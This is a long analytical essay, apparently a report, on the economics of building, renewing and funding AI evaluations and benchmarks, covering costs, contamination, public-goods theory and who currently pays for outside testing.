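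Saturation matters less for safety decisions than the theory implies. If every leading chatbot handles 300 emergency cases correctly, the test can't rank them, but it still shows that each one's miss rate is probably below 1%, and it could detect a decline in a later model. Contamination does more damage, because a chatbot that has memorised 300 answers may fail on the next patient. A hospital choosing between products therefore needs to replace the easy cases, while a regulator enforcing a minimum standard can keep them as long as they stay secret and medically correct.

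### Do harder questions cost more?

The third proposition is that replacement items get more expensive as models improve. Esposito and Zhang write C(θ) for the lowest cost of producing an item of difficulty θ. They assume that harder items cost more and that each further step in difficulty adds more to the cost than the last. A useful replacement has to have a difficulty close to the models' ability, c, so it costs about C(c), which grows at an increasing rate as c rises.

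They assume this rising marginal cost and do not derive it. Their reason for it is that few professionals combine deep expertise with skill in writing tests and a knowledge of how AI systems fail. Hiring more ordinary experts, they argue, mostly produces more easy questions. (They also use the theory to argue that private builders invest too little.)

Esposito and Zhang use pay data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned on average 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. This premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after controlling for field, credentials and experience. Esposito and Zhang say the gap stayed large when they also controlled for completion time, but they don't give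 the adjusted figure.

The evidence isn't independent. micro1's page for the paper by Esposito and Zhang lists Esposito as the company's chief economist, a connection the working paper doesn't mention. Both also wrote a paper with Ali Ansari, micro1's founder and chief executive. That paper, *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), argues that AI will have a lasting need for human data work. Like Mercor, micro1 gains if customers believe expert labour is scarce.

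Even at face value, the data support only part of the claim, that people earn more for harder tasks. To show that costs accelerate, Esposito and Zhang would need to compare all four quarters, not just the top and bottom. The data also compare tasks with one another, whereas the claim is about change over time as models improve. And the tasks that people find hard aren't always the ones that models fail.

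The pay gap is also small compared with the other costs of a case. Raising a doctor's pay by 28%, from $150 to $192 an hour, would raise the cost of an accepted medical case from $1,500 to $1,920. Longer writing times could add more to the cost. In ClinConsensus, the Chinese benchmark, physicians reported spending twice as long on hard cases as on easy ones. If the writing time for the medical test doubled from four hours to eight, a case would cost $2,500 at $150 an hour and $3,200 at $192.

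### APEX after a year

Mercor's APEX benchmark shows how quickly a test can age. When it launched in 2025, the best model, GPT-5, scored 64.2%. That December, Foody, Nitski and Vidgen (2025) announced in *Expanding the AI Productivity Index (APEX)* that Mercor had doubled the secret test set from 200 tasks to 400, made the tasks more complex and simplified the grading. GPT-5 still led, with 67%. The new version therefore seems to have raised the same model's score by about three points, although Mercor had meant the tasks to be harder.

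Top scores have since passed 80% in two of the four jobs, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index*. The table compares them with the top scores from December 2025 rather than those at launch, which is fairer if Mercor hasn't changed the 400 tasks since December.

| Job | Best score, December 2025 | Best score, 2026 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management consulting | 64.0% | 87.0% | 23.0 |
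| Investment banking | 63.0% | 83.6% | 20.6 |
| Medicine | 65.5% | 76.8% | 11.3 |
| Law | 77.9% | 79.7% | 1.8 |

The best 2026 scores in consulting, banking, law and medicine average 81.8%, but they belong to three different models. Gemini 4 Argon leads in consulting and banking, is third in law, and is outside the top three in medicine. If it scored 71% or more in medicine, it would average at least 80% overall.

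A test with high scores can still be useful if it separates the top models. In banking, first place leads third by 6.8 points. In consulting, the top three models are within 0.7 points of one another, so those tasks now do little to distinguish them.

The top score in law, unlike the others, has barely moved. The remaining tasks may be hard, or the criteria that models still miss may be wrong or disputed, as some of HealthBench's were. If the criteria are at fault, the law tasks are nearly used up at a score of 80%. Before paying for new tasks, a builder should have lawyers read the criteria that every model fails, which would cost very little.

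Stricter scoring can also keep a test useful for longer. Mercor describes a measure that counts only tasks on which a model meets every criterion, in addition to the average share of criteria met. The stricter measure leaves more room for improvement without new tasks, but a good answer would fail if a single criterion were faulty.

At this pace, the consulting tasks may last about two years. Esposito and Zhang cite the earlier case of SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks on which models passed human performance within 18 months of its release. A test that ranks the leading models can therefore realistically last one or two years. Four years seems possible only for a secret test of minimum standards.

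### What renewal costs each year

At the prices in the medical budget, each new medical case costs $337.50 for checking the automated grader and $225 for the human baseline, in addition to the cost of writing and review.

| Useful life | New cases a year | Writing and review | With grader check and baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 500 | $750,000 | $1.03 million |
| Two years | 250 | $375,000 | $516,000 |
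| Four years | 125 | $187,500 | $258,000 |

With a two-year life, four years of renewal would cost $2.06 million, more than the $1.87 million cost of building the whole test. These figures leave out permanent staff and assume that a new case costs as much as an old one. If writing and review rose to $3,200 a case, as in the example above, they would cost $800,000 a year with a two-year life, which is more than a one-year life costs at the original price.

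Esposito and Zhang express renewal as

next year's validity = (1 − δ) × this year's validity + renewal

where δ is the share lost each year. To keep validity steady, the builder has to replace exactly what was lost. Replacing some cases every year, as Wohnig and colleagues propose, spreads the cost and leaves enough old cases in place to compare scores from one year to the next.

Keeping a test's cases secret makes it last longer. Mercor keeps its 400 scored tasks private and publishes 100 similar ones for researchers. But when a developer runs the model on its own servers, every test run sends the cases to those servers, so the test's builder needs an agreement that the developer won't keep them.

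### What it costs to run a test

Running costs are highest for agents, which work through many steps, such as browsing websites or writing and running code. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that testing nine models on nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, cost about $40,000. The testing took 21,730 attempts, at about $1.84 each.

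Costs vary widely around the average. One run through GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants, cost anywhere from $7.80 to $2,829, depending on the model and the software around it. Spending more didn't reliably produce better results. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent succeeded on 40% of tasks for $1,577 and another on 42% for $171.

Most of these prices cover a single run, which isn't enough when reliability matters. On one customer service benchmark, an agent's success rate fell from 60% on one attempt to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight. Doing every run on the leaderboard eight times would raise the bill from $40,000 to about $320,000, which is close to the yearly cost of writing new medical cases if each set lasts two years.

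A medical chatbot that only replies to messages is much cheaper to test. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, paid an average of $0.27 for an automated judge to grade a long research report against about 300 criteria. At that price, grading one chatbot's answers to 500 medical cases would cost $137. But using human graders to compare one model's work with professionals' work on GDPval costs more than $100,000.

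Falling computing prices may not solve the problem for agents. Cottier (2025) estimated in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. But newer models do better when developers let them compute for longer, so he expected thorough testing of the newest ones to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. Waiting for prices to fall would save money, but by then many more people could afford to use the same capabilities.

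### Asking fewer questions

Evaluators can often remove most of the questions from a test with little change in how the models rank. Hugging Face describes research that cut the computing needed for HELM, a large collection of language model tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking. Other researchers replaced 14,000 general knowledge questions with 100 and got scores within about 2% of those from the full set. This works because most questions either distinguish between models in much the same way as other questions do or don't distinguish between them at all.

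Adaptive testing goes further by choosing questions for each model as it answers. In *Leveraging computerized adaptive testing for cost-effective evaluation of large language models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried this on 38 models with 2,815 secret multiple-choice questions from a Chinese exam for medical students. The software starts with a random question and estimates the model's ability from the answer. It then repeatedly picks the unused question that should be most informative at that level and updates the estimate, until the uncertainty is small enough.

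The short test used an average of 37 questions per model, or 1.3% of the bank, and took 8.4 minutes instead of 6.85 hours. Its estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank, and the ranking was the same. The identical ranking must be partly luck, because the full bank put the top two models only 0.01 apart on a scale where each short test had a standard error of about 0.3.

Zheng and colleagues also project that the cost per model could fall from about $1,475 to under $5 on a different benchmark, which has 59,254 questions. At the same price per question, running their own question bank would cost about $70 per model in full and $1 with adaptive testing.

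Adaptive testing saves money on what is already the cheapest part of a medical question test, but it requires data on how hard each question is, which is expensive to collect. This bank had answers from more than 40,000 medical students. A new bank has no such data, and having just 100 physicians answer the 500-case medical test would cost $3.75 million.

Adaptive tests send fewer questions to developers, which slows contamination. But they tend to reuse the most informative questions, so those may wear out first.

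Agent tests are much harder to shrink. Hugging Face reports that the best method, keeping only tasks that agents have passed 30% to 70% of the time, cuts costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Agent benchmarks often have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, and each remaining task is a long and expensive series of steps. Results also vary between attempts, so evaluators have to repeat the tasks they keep. This filter would cut the leaderboard's bill for eight repeats from $320,000 to between $91,000 and $160,000, which is still at least twice the cost of running every task once.

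Neither method helps much with rare failures. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 emergency cases, no matter how the software selects them. An adaptive test also gives strong models few easy questions, so it could fail to catch a model that handles difficult diagnoses but misses an obvious emergency. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a required set of basic safety questions. They don't consider their test a substitute for clinical validation.

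### Can AI write the replacements?

Two recent benchmarks suggest that AI can write new items for almost nothing. FinInteract tests whether a model notices that a financial question is ambiguous. For example, a question about Meta's operating income for 2023 could refer to the whole company's $46.75 billion or the $62.87 billion from its "Family of Apps" segment.

Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *FinInteract*, had GPT-5 write each question from a company filing, along with a hidden detail that settled the question's meaning. Software removed malformed questions. Two OpenAI models then made ten attempts to answer each question without the hidden detail, and the researchers dropped any question for which at least two attempts found both the intended meaning and the right answer. Only 11.3% of the passages they tried led to an accepted question, but the model fees were $0.31 per accepted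 question, or about $54 for all 173.

That price doesn't include pay for the people who checked the questions. The finance professionals who worked on FinInteract earned $50 an hour. If two of them spent 15 minutes each on a question, their time would cost $25, about 80 times the model fees.

Human checks were also necessary. Wang and colleagues examined the nine questions about when a company records its revenue. In most of them, neither answer was the total a non-expert would have in mind, and the team recommends rebuilding that category.

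DRBench Pro has 144 research assignments with 44,102 grading criteria in total. Huang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to follow links between Wikipedia articles, select related topics and turn each link into a criterion. The model calls cost $1,610.61, or about $11 per assignment and less than four cents per criterion. A criterion in APEX cost about $86, more than 2,000 times as much.

The $1,610.61 covers only the 48 starting topics, out of 240, that the researchers kept. If the discarded topics cost the same amount each, the full bill was about $8,050. Neither figure includes pay for the ten PhD-level annotators who checked the automated judge on 3,695 criteria, with at least two people labelling each one. If each label took a minute and annotators earned $50 an hour, two labels per criterion would cost about $6,200.

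The annotators checked whether reports met the criteria, not whether the criteria matter. In one assignment, about the origins of dungeon-exploring computer games, a report lost credit for not mentioning that programmers used preset "seed" numbers to generate large worlds. Huang and colleagues themselves call this detail an optional extension. A medical test that deducted credit for missing optional details would penalise good, short answers.

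Both benchmarks are still hard for models. The best model Wang and colleagues tested on all 173 questions got 28.9% right when it had to ask about the meaning, and 91.9% when they supplied it. The best agent on DRBench Pro covered 57% of the expected material. This is evidence against Esposito and Zhang's assumption that difficult items must be expensive. GPT-5 could write questions that strong models failed because it had a detail the test-taker lacked. A medical test could do the same by taking a case from a real record and withholding an important symptom until the chatbot asks about it.

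Using AI to draft new cases saves writing time but gives experts more drafts to review. In the medical budget, each draft needs two one-hour reviews, which together cost $300. Even if the drafts are free, each accepted case therefore costs $300 divided by the share of drafts that reviewers accept. This is cheaper than paying $1,500 for a doctor-written case only if reviewers accept more than one draft in five. If they accept 50 out of 110, as physicians did in an earlier example, each case costs $660, and replacing 250 cases a year would cost $165,000 instead of $375,000. At the 11.3% acceptance rate for FinInteract's passages, each case would cost about $2,650.

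Software can reject the worst drafts before any expert sees them, as it did for FinInteract, but this gives the software a large influence over the test. Brooks (2026), in *What Reaches Expert Review?*, generated 32,000 items for personality questionnaires and used software to choose sets of 40 for experts to review. The software used a language model to compare the items' meanings, and Brooks tried five models. Every completed set covered all the intended topics, yet sets chosen with different models had a median of only six items in common. Brooks didn't test the items on people, so the study can't show which set was best. A builder who screens drafts automatically should also give experts a random sample of the rejects.

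The best evidence that AI-written questions work comes from classrooms. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reports on short multiple-choice exams taken by 1,686 students in 91 US college classes. For 71 classes, an OpenAI model wrote questions from the course materials, evaluated its own drafts and selected the ten it rated hardest. The other 20 classes, all in statistics, got questions that experts wrote for a national exam for high school students.

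The AI-written questions separated strong students from weak ones about as well as the experts' questions did, but they were easier. Students got about 60% of them right, compared with 39% of the experts' questions. The comparison is rough because Isley and colleagues didn't assign the exams at random, and the AI-written ones covered many subjects besides statistics.

The result is still more encouraging than that of California's bar exam, where 45% of the AI-written questions performed badly. But a question that distinguishes stronger college students from weaker ones may be far too easy for a leading model. Isley's team also dropped questions when the model judging them disagreed with the answer key. This helps catch errors, but it also removes questions the model can't answer, which are the ones most needed in a test of AI. Taking the answers from sources outside the model, such as company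 filings or court judgments, avoids this problem.

AI also has trouble replacing the rarest kinds of item. When Wang and colleagues had their system write new questions that a small model couldn't answer, it produced 99 about which part of a company was meant but only 36 about when revenue counts. Only 30 of the 1,847 passages in their pool were mainly about revenue timing. Medical records have the same imbalance, since they contain many coughs and few cases of meningitis, so doctors will probably have to keep writing many of the emergency questions themselves.

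## Whether a validated evaluation is a public good

If someone built the 500-case medical test and published the results, every hospital, regulator and patient could use them without paying. Economists call this a public good and expect markets to supply too little of it. Esposito and Zhang argue on these grounds that private builders invest too little in benchmarks. Their argument works well for published scores but less well for the test items, which account for much of the cost and which a builder can keep secret.

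### Rivalry and excludability

A good is non-rival if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable if nobody can practicably stop others from using it. The economist Paul Samuelson's 1954 definition of public goods, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, covers only the first property, though textbooks tend to credit him with both. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, finds that Richard Musgrave was the first to define public goods by both properties, in 1969.

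Many goods have only one of these two properties. A film in a half-empty cinema is non-rival, but the cinema can turn people away, so economists call it a club good. Fish in the open sea are a common-pool resource, because nobody can keep others from fishing there and every catch leaves fewer for others. The parts of an AI evaluation also fall into different groups.

| Part of the evaluation | Does use wear it out? | Can the owner keep people out? | Closest type |
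|---|---|---|---|
| Published items | Yes, if developers train on them | No | Common-pool resource |
| Held-out items | Slowly, with each test run | Yes | Club good |
| Published method | Very little | No | Public good |
| Published score | No | No | Public good |

Published test items are less like national defence, the standard example of a public good, than like a fish stock, because some uses leave less for everyone else. Many researchers can read the same emergency vignettes, but a developer who trains a model on them, even by accident, spoils them as a test of that model for everyone. Esposito and Zhang call a frontier benchmark non-rival because one research group's use doesn't prevent another's, but in their own equations an item distinguishes less well between models as developers become familiar with it.

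Held-out items are excludable, and a builder can decide how excludable to make each one. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work such as law and finance, describes three sets of items in its *Methodology*. Anyone can see a small public set, companies can license a larger private set for their own testing, and Vals AI never releases the final set, which produces its published scores. The licensed set is a club good, with the license fee serving as the membership fee.

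The method includes the definition of what the test measures, the way experts wrote the items and the evidence of validity. Other builders can copy all of this without using it up. But Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that one part, the scoring formula, can become less useful once developers know it. Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, has a public formula for turning votes into rankings, so developers can tune their models to it.

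The published score is the clearest public good. After one hospital uses it to learn how often a chatbot misses emergencies, the next hospital can still use it, and nobody can stop a journalist from repeating it. An evaluator could instead sell scores only to subscribers, which would make them a club good. But other hospitals would then have to choose a chatbot without that information, even though telling them would cost nothing.

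### Why builders may spend too little

The underinvestment argument has three premises:

1. Valid scores benefit people who do not pay for them.
2. The builder captures only a share of the benefit.
3. Nobody else makes up the difference.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with two people who would both like a radio station. The medical test, which costs $1.87 million to build, presents the same problem. Suppose two hospital chains would each gain $1.25 million from it. If they split the cost, each comes out $315,000 ahead. If one pays alone, it loses $620,000 and the other gains $1.25 million. Whatever one chain does, the other is better off not paying, so neither pays and the test isn't built.

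Esposito and Zhang compare what a private builder would spend with what would be best for society. They write I for spending on validity, B for the validity it buys, V(B) for the value of that validity to everyone and C(I) for the cost. A planner who cares about everyone would choose I to maximise

V(B) − C(I)

and would keep spending until the last dollar bought exactly a dollar's worth of value:

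V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

A private builder captures only a share of the value, α, which is between 0 and 1. Economists call this share appropriability. The builder maximises αV(B) − C(I) and stops when

α × V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

Because α is less than 1, each extra dollar spent brings the builder less than it brings society. If each extra dollar also adds less value than the last, the builder spends less than would be best for society.

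A builder who captures only a share α of an evaluation's value stops spending too soon, and the size of the shortfall depends on the shape of the value curve. Suppose spending I produces value V = k√I, and the only cost is the money spent. A planner who counts all the value would spend k²/4, while the builder would spend α²k²/4, a fraction α² of the optimum. A builder with a 30% share would therefore spend 9% of the optimum.

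If k is 2,000, for instance, the planner spends $1 million and creates $2 million of value, for a net gain of $1 million. The builder spends $90,000 and creates $600,000 of value, of which it keeps $180,000. The builder spends 91% less than the planner, but society's net gain falls only by about half, to $510,000, because each additional dollar creates less value than the one before.

The square root is only a convenient choice. If value rose with the fourth root of spending, the same 30% share would lead to spending at 20% of the optimum. If value rose with the three-quarters power of spending, the figure would be 0.8%.

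If a test is useless until it is finished, a builder will fund either all of it or none of it. A builder who collects 30% of the test's value to society will fund the $1.87 million test only if it is worth at least $6.2 million. If it is worth $10 million, the builder collects $3 million and builds it, so there is no underinvestment. If it is worth $5 million, the builder would collect only $1.5 million and doesn't start, although society would have gained more than $3 million after costs.

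The 9% therefore can't be used to estimate how much the world underspends on AI evaluations. Nobody has measured α, and Esposito and Zhang list it among the open questions. Their model also assumes the third premise, because it has only one builder and no funding from universities, governments or charities.

### Private reasons to build a good test

The producer of almost anything captures only part of its value, so the second premise matters only if an evaluation's producer captures a small share. For some evaluations, that share may be quite large.

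Developers need good tests to improve their own products. Vals AI's *About Vals* attributes the rapid progress of AI to "hill-climbing", which means setting a measurable target, finding where a model falls short and improving it. If a developer earned $100 million a year from a medical chatbot and better testing raised that revenue by 2%, the extra $2 million would cover the cost of the medical test within a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists other benefits of rigorous outside assessment, such as finding faults before they cause expensive incidents, winning over hesitant customers and having evidence to show in court.

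Companies that sell expert labour can treat a benchmark as advertising. APEX shows AI developers what Mercor's professionals can produce, and more than $500,000 may be a reasonable price for that. According to *Public Benchmarks Enable Private Evaluations*, from the investment research firm Sacra, Surge AI has also built public benchmarks to demonstrate the quality of its evaluations.

Testing companies have a similar reason to publish results. Sacra's *Vals AI* describes a "credibility flywheel" in which public results bring press coverage, coverage brings customers, and the customers' own tasks and feedback improve the next benchmark. Customers pay for private tests on their own data because they have seen the public ones. This is an analyst's view of the business, and it doesn't show that private sales cover the cost of the public tests.

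British lighthouses often got their money in much the same way. Nobody could charge passing ships for the light, but ports could charge ships that docked, and part of the fee paid for the lighthouse. Economists call this coupling a public good with a private one. It can fail if a competitor sells only the private good. The encyclopedia gives the example of a shopping centre with free parking that loses customers to a cheaper centre next door, whose shoppers use the same car park. Vals AI is better protected, because a competitor that published no benchmarks would have trouble benefiting from Vals AI's reputation.

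The third premise can also be disputed, because people often contribute to public goods even when they would gain more by not contributing. In a typical experiment, ten students get €10 each and decide how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and shares equally. If everyone puts in everything, each leaves with €20, but a student who keeps the €10 while the other nine contribute everything leaves with €28. Purely self-interested students would therefore contribute nothing, yet contributions usually total 40% to 60% of the maximum.

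Academics who build benchmarks, and doctors who check them without pay, are like participants in public goods experiments who contribute to a shared fund. Contributions in these experiments fall when people play repeatedly, which is a bad sign for tests that need new items every year. People may be enthusiastic enough to build a test but lose interest by the time its items need replacing.

### Where private motives fall short

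All these motives favour tests that bring in customers. Banks, law firms and AI developers will pay for testing, so finance, law and coding get benchmarks. A test of advice for people with a rare disease would have few buyers. One exception is Vals AI's work with two non-profits on Public Benefits Bench, which tests whether AI can answer questions about SNAP, the US food assistance programme. A company that profits from its reputation can evidently afford some projects like this, but one example doesn't show that it will cover every neglected field.

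Builders with nothing else to sell are in a harder position. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) observes that people without market power struggle to get paid for the information they produce, so more of it comes from those who already have that power. A group of emergency doctors might write an excellent test but have no chatbot, recruitment platform or consulting service to sell alongside it.

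Private funding can also lead to a badly designed evaluation. Esposito and Zhang extend their model to let a company spend money on influencing which items count. The company gains more from doing so when a high score is worth more and when the benchmark is easier to influence. It doesn't have to falsify anything. In the triage study, the choice of emergencies changed the miss rate from about a half to about a sixth, so a developer who could choose the mix of emergencies could greatly change the headline result.

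A company that wins customers from its rivals with a flattering test may create no social value to capture, which is a different problem from a low α. Total spending on evaluations could look adequate while spending on validity stayed low. Selective reporting has the same effect. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tried 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the strongest.

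Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, offer some evidence that popular benchmarks neglect what people want. They used a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks AI should take over or help with, then had a language model match the items in a widely used collection of benchmarks to types of work. The items seldom matched the work that respondents most wanted improved, and the maths benchmarks were a particularly poor match. Haupt's team acknowledges that the study counts only workers' wishes. Patients might rank the same items quite differently.

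The underinvestment argument therefore seems strongest for evidence of validity in fields where customers have little money, and weakest for tests of profitable skills such as coding. The benchmarks with published prices fit this pattern, since their builders paid for thousands of test items but no outcome studies. That doesn't prove the argument, because an outcome study might not be worth its cost even to society as a whole when the model it tests will be gone in a year.

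### Problems that more tests would not solve

People sometimes cite several other market failures affecting AI in medicine, law and finance as reasons to fund evaluations, but those failures need different remedies.

If a company's AI agent makes a bad trade or sends a false legal claim, the loss may fall on the other party, who never chose the agent. The developer may already know that its product does this and have little reason to fix it. In that case, a better test would only confirm the fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that when such harms are large and hard to observe, disclosure won't restore the incentive to prevent them, so liability rules must. A company that has to pay for the damage would have its own reason to buy a good test.

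Buyers' inability to judge quality can also ruin a market, as the economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 using the example of used cars. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they won't pay extra for a good one, and sellers stop offering good ones. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose whether to rely on AI systems of unknown quality. They used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common.

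Giving participants partial information about quality helped them avoid the bad systems and markedly improved the results. Even with full information, they still relied on AI too little. A hospital's buyers may react the same way to an excellent test report. The remedy is disclosure that buyers can trust, such as certification or an audit, which may not require a new test. If a developer already has good results that it hasn't shared, requiring it to publish them costs far less than testing another 500 cases.

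Organisations can also spend too much on testing, rather than too little, when they duplicate each other's work. Esposito and Zhang describe organisations that each pay experts to review the same AI products because they don't trust the public benchmarks, then keep what they learn to themselves. If 20 hospital groups each spend $200,000 testing the same chatbot, the total is $4 million, more than twice the cost of the medical test. They could save money by sharing results or relying on one independent assessment, as *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests.

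Some repetition is worth paying for, because hospitals serve different patients and a second team may catch the first team's mistakes. In the triage study, it took a second team to find that the miss rate changed with the format of the answers. That team could do this cheaply because the first had published its cases.

### Public design with private items

Publishing a test's items helps other researchers check it but also makes it less useful over time. Truong and colleagues propose a compromise in which the builder publishes a benchmark's design (what it is meant to measure and the evidence that it does) but hides its content (the questions, answer key and scoring rules).

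Their model is the SAT, a US university entrance exam. Its owner, the College Board, keeps the questions secret but publishes detailed specifications, along with studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software in a similar way. It runs each company's software on images the company has never seen, then publishes the methods and results.

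The AI benchmarks at either extreme of openness do worse. HELM, a collection of language model tests from Stanford, publishes almost everything, so developers can train their models on it. Scale AI keeps the questions for its SEAL leaderboards secret, so outsiders can't check the results. It also sells training data to AI developers, who may have trained their models on similar tasks.

Esposito and Zhang use an equation for renewal to reach nearly the same proposal. In their model, publishing a test's items makes it lose validity faster, while publishing the procedures makes the builder more accountable, which leads to better replacement items. They assume both effects rather than measuring them, so the model mostly restates the proposal. The first assumption has plenty of support elsewhere, but there is less evidence that open procedures lead to better items.

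The proposal fits the economics well. Keeping the items secret protects the test and makes them a club good, so the builder can charge for access to them while the score and the design stay free for everyone.

Keeping test items secret has a serious drawback, however, because outsiders can't check them for errors. Hisada's team found the contradictory and unfinished criteria in HealthBench because OpenAI had published them. If the rubrics had been secret, the instruction to deduct points for good advice about waiting for an ambulance might still be in use. A builder who hides the items should pay outside doctors to inspect them under a confidentiality agreement and publish what they find. At an hour per case and $150 an hour, one review of the medical test would cost $75,000, or 4% of its budget.

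Truong and colleagues would also keep the scoring thresholds secret, which seems wrong for a safety test. A hospital that doesn't know what passing requires can't decide whether to trust a chatbot that has passed. Licensing bodies publish their pass marks without revealing the answers.

Hiding the items may not always make scores more trustworthy, either. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated six AI developers, 51 groups of users, a regulator, investors and the media. Each benchmark used its own weights to score the developers' models on abilities such as coding, communication and safety. Over 40 rounds, the developers used their scores to decide what to work on.

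The simulation compared each benchmark score with user satisfaction. When benchmarks kept their items and weights private, the gap shrank on most benchmarks but grew on a few, depending on which abilities the private version rewarded. A private benchmark with the wrong content will still steer developers in the wrong direction. Dave and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis to test, since they set the users' needs and the scoring rules themselves. Still, three of the four researchers had also worked on the proposal for private items, so they had no obvious reason to look for exceptions to it.

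### The case against funding more evaluations

The argument so far assumes that better tests do more good than harm. Some people who work on preventing catastrophic risks from AI reject that assumption, at least for tests of what the most advanced models can do. If they are right, the first premise fails, because the public should not want more tests that harm it.

One argument is that capability tests speed up AI development. A benchmark gives developers a target, shows them which methods work and helps the leader attract investment. Vals AI makes nearly the same point about hill-climbing (repeatedly improving a model's score on a benchmark) and gives it as a reason to build more benchmarks. Dave and colleagues also say that lasting benchmarks set a direction for later research.

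Suppose, in the worked example, that a test's side effects cancel a fixed share of its value to society. A builder who captures 30% of the value and ignores the harm still spends too little unless the side effects cancel more than 70% of it. Harm that large is hard to believe for a test of whether chatbots recognise meningitis, because developers who tune their models to recognise it are doing what the test's builder hoped for, provided they don't simply memorise the cases. But someone worried about losing control of AI could well think that a test of how well a model can improve other AI systems does more harm than good.

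Haupt's team has a formula that helps here. It gives the best weight for an item in a benchmark when developers respond to the score:

v = xw ÷ (x + rs)

Here w is the value to society of improving on the item, x is how easily developers can improve, s is how noisy the results are, and r is how much developers dislike risk. If improvement would be harmful, w and the best weight are both negative, so a model should lose points for being more capable. This suggests that evaluators should report dangerous abilities as hazards and never rank them on a leaderboard that developers can try to top.

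Critics also argue that outside evaluations change little. They say they know of no advanced model that an outside test has blocked or delayed, and that the people running the tests should campaign for laws instead. Worse, testing may shift the burden of proof. A drug company has to show that its medicine is safe before selling it, whereas an AI developer can release a model unless someone shows it is dangerous. Each test that finds no problem reassures politicians, even if it covered only a few of the ways a model could fail.

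Defenders of evaluations reply that a legislature can hardly require developers to pass a safety test that nobody has written, and that a regulator with no working methods might take years to develop them. Dave and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act now requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them under standardised protocols. Defenders also point to US drug regulation, in which the government built up its powers over decades before requiring companies, from 1962, to prove that new drugs worked.

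Both sides could be right about different tests. A capability score that nobody has to act on may well do more for a developer's marketing than for public safety. The medical test is easier to defend because it informs the decision whether to release a chatbot, and the developer has to pass it before release. But if no one is willing to act on a failure, the $1.87 million is better spent on something else.

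## Who pays for AI evaluations now

AI developers run most of the evaluations they publish, and a small group of charities, companies and governments pays for much of the rest. Nobody publishes a figure for total spending. The British government planned to spend about $80 million on its AI testing institute in 2026/27, and the US government planned to spend about $10 million on its equivalent. A European regulator got some of its tests through a $200,000 grant from a charity. These sums are a tiny fraction of the leading developers' revenue, but that doesn't prove they are too low.

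### The funding map

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examines which organisation carried out every evaluation cited in 75 system cards and who funded that organisation.

Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal. The remaining 166 or so average about two per system card. The same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly across developers, and some received money from developers whose models they helped test. Their funding came from a few recurring charities, companies and governments, and was significantly more concentrated than random allocation would produce. The pool of evaluators is also small. *Frontier AI Auditing* names METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of private evaluators,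 many of which focus on particular risks.

The map includes only what evaluators and funders disclose. If a developer pays for an outside test and keeps the result to itself, the test doesn't appear. The 68% is a share of evaluations, not of spending. An automated run that takes an afternoon counts as much as a study that takes dozens of doctors a month to complete, so the developers' share of spending could be much higher or lower.

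A larger dataset also suggests that outside checks are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party reported a score. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the 5% threshold about half the time, so a second evaluation is often informative. But hardly anyone needs a second evaluation of most of these models, and the 98.2% figure would be more worrying if it covered only the models that hospitals and banks use.

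### What developers leave out

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. It draws on 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scores each report from 0 to 3 on each topic, with 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result and 3 for enough detail to interpret the result.

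Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of that gap comes from how the team found its sources. A developer that ignored a topic scored zero, whereas an outside paper entered the dataset because a search for that topic found it. The 0.77 may also overstate developers' performance, since reports published at release averaged 0.56 for companies and 0.77 for academic groups, the best-scoring sector.

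The trend over time is more informative because it compares developers with themselves. The average score on environmental costs fell from 2.25 for reports from the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those from the third quarter of 2025, although developers still knew how to measure electricity use. One person Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies avoided reporting anything that made them look bad. Another said their company played down bias because of the political climate.

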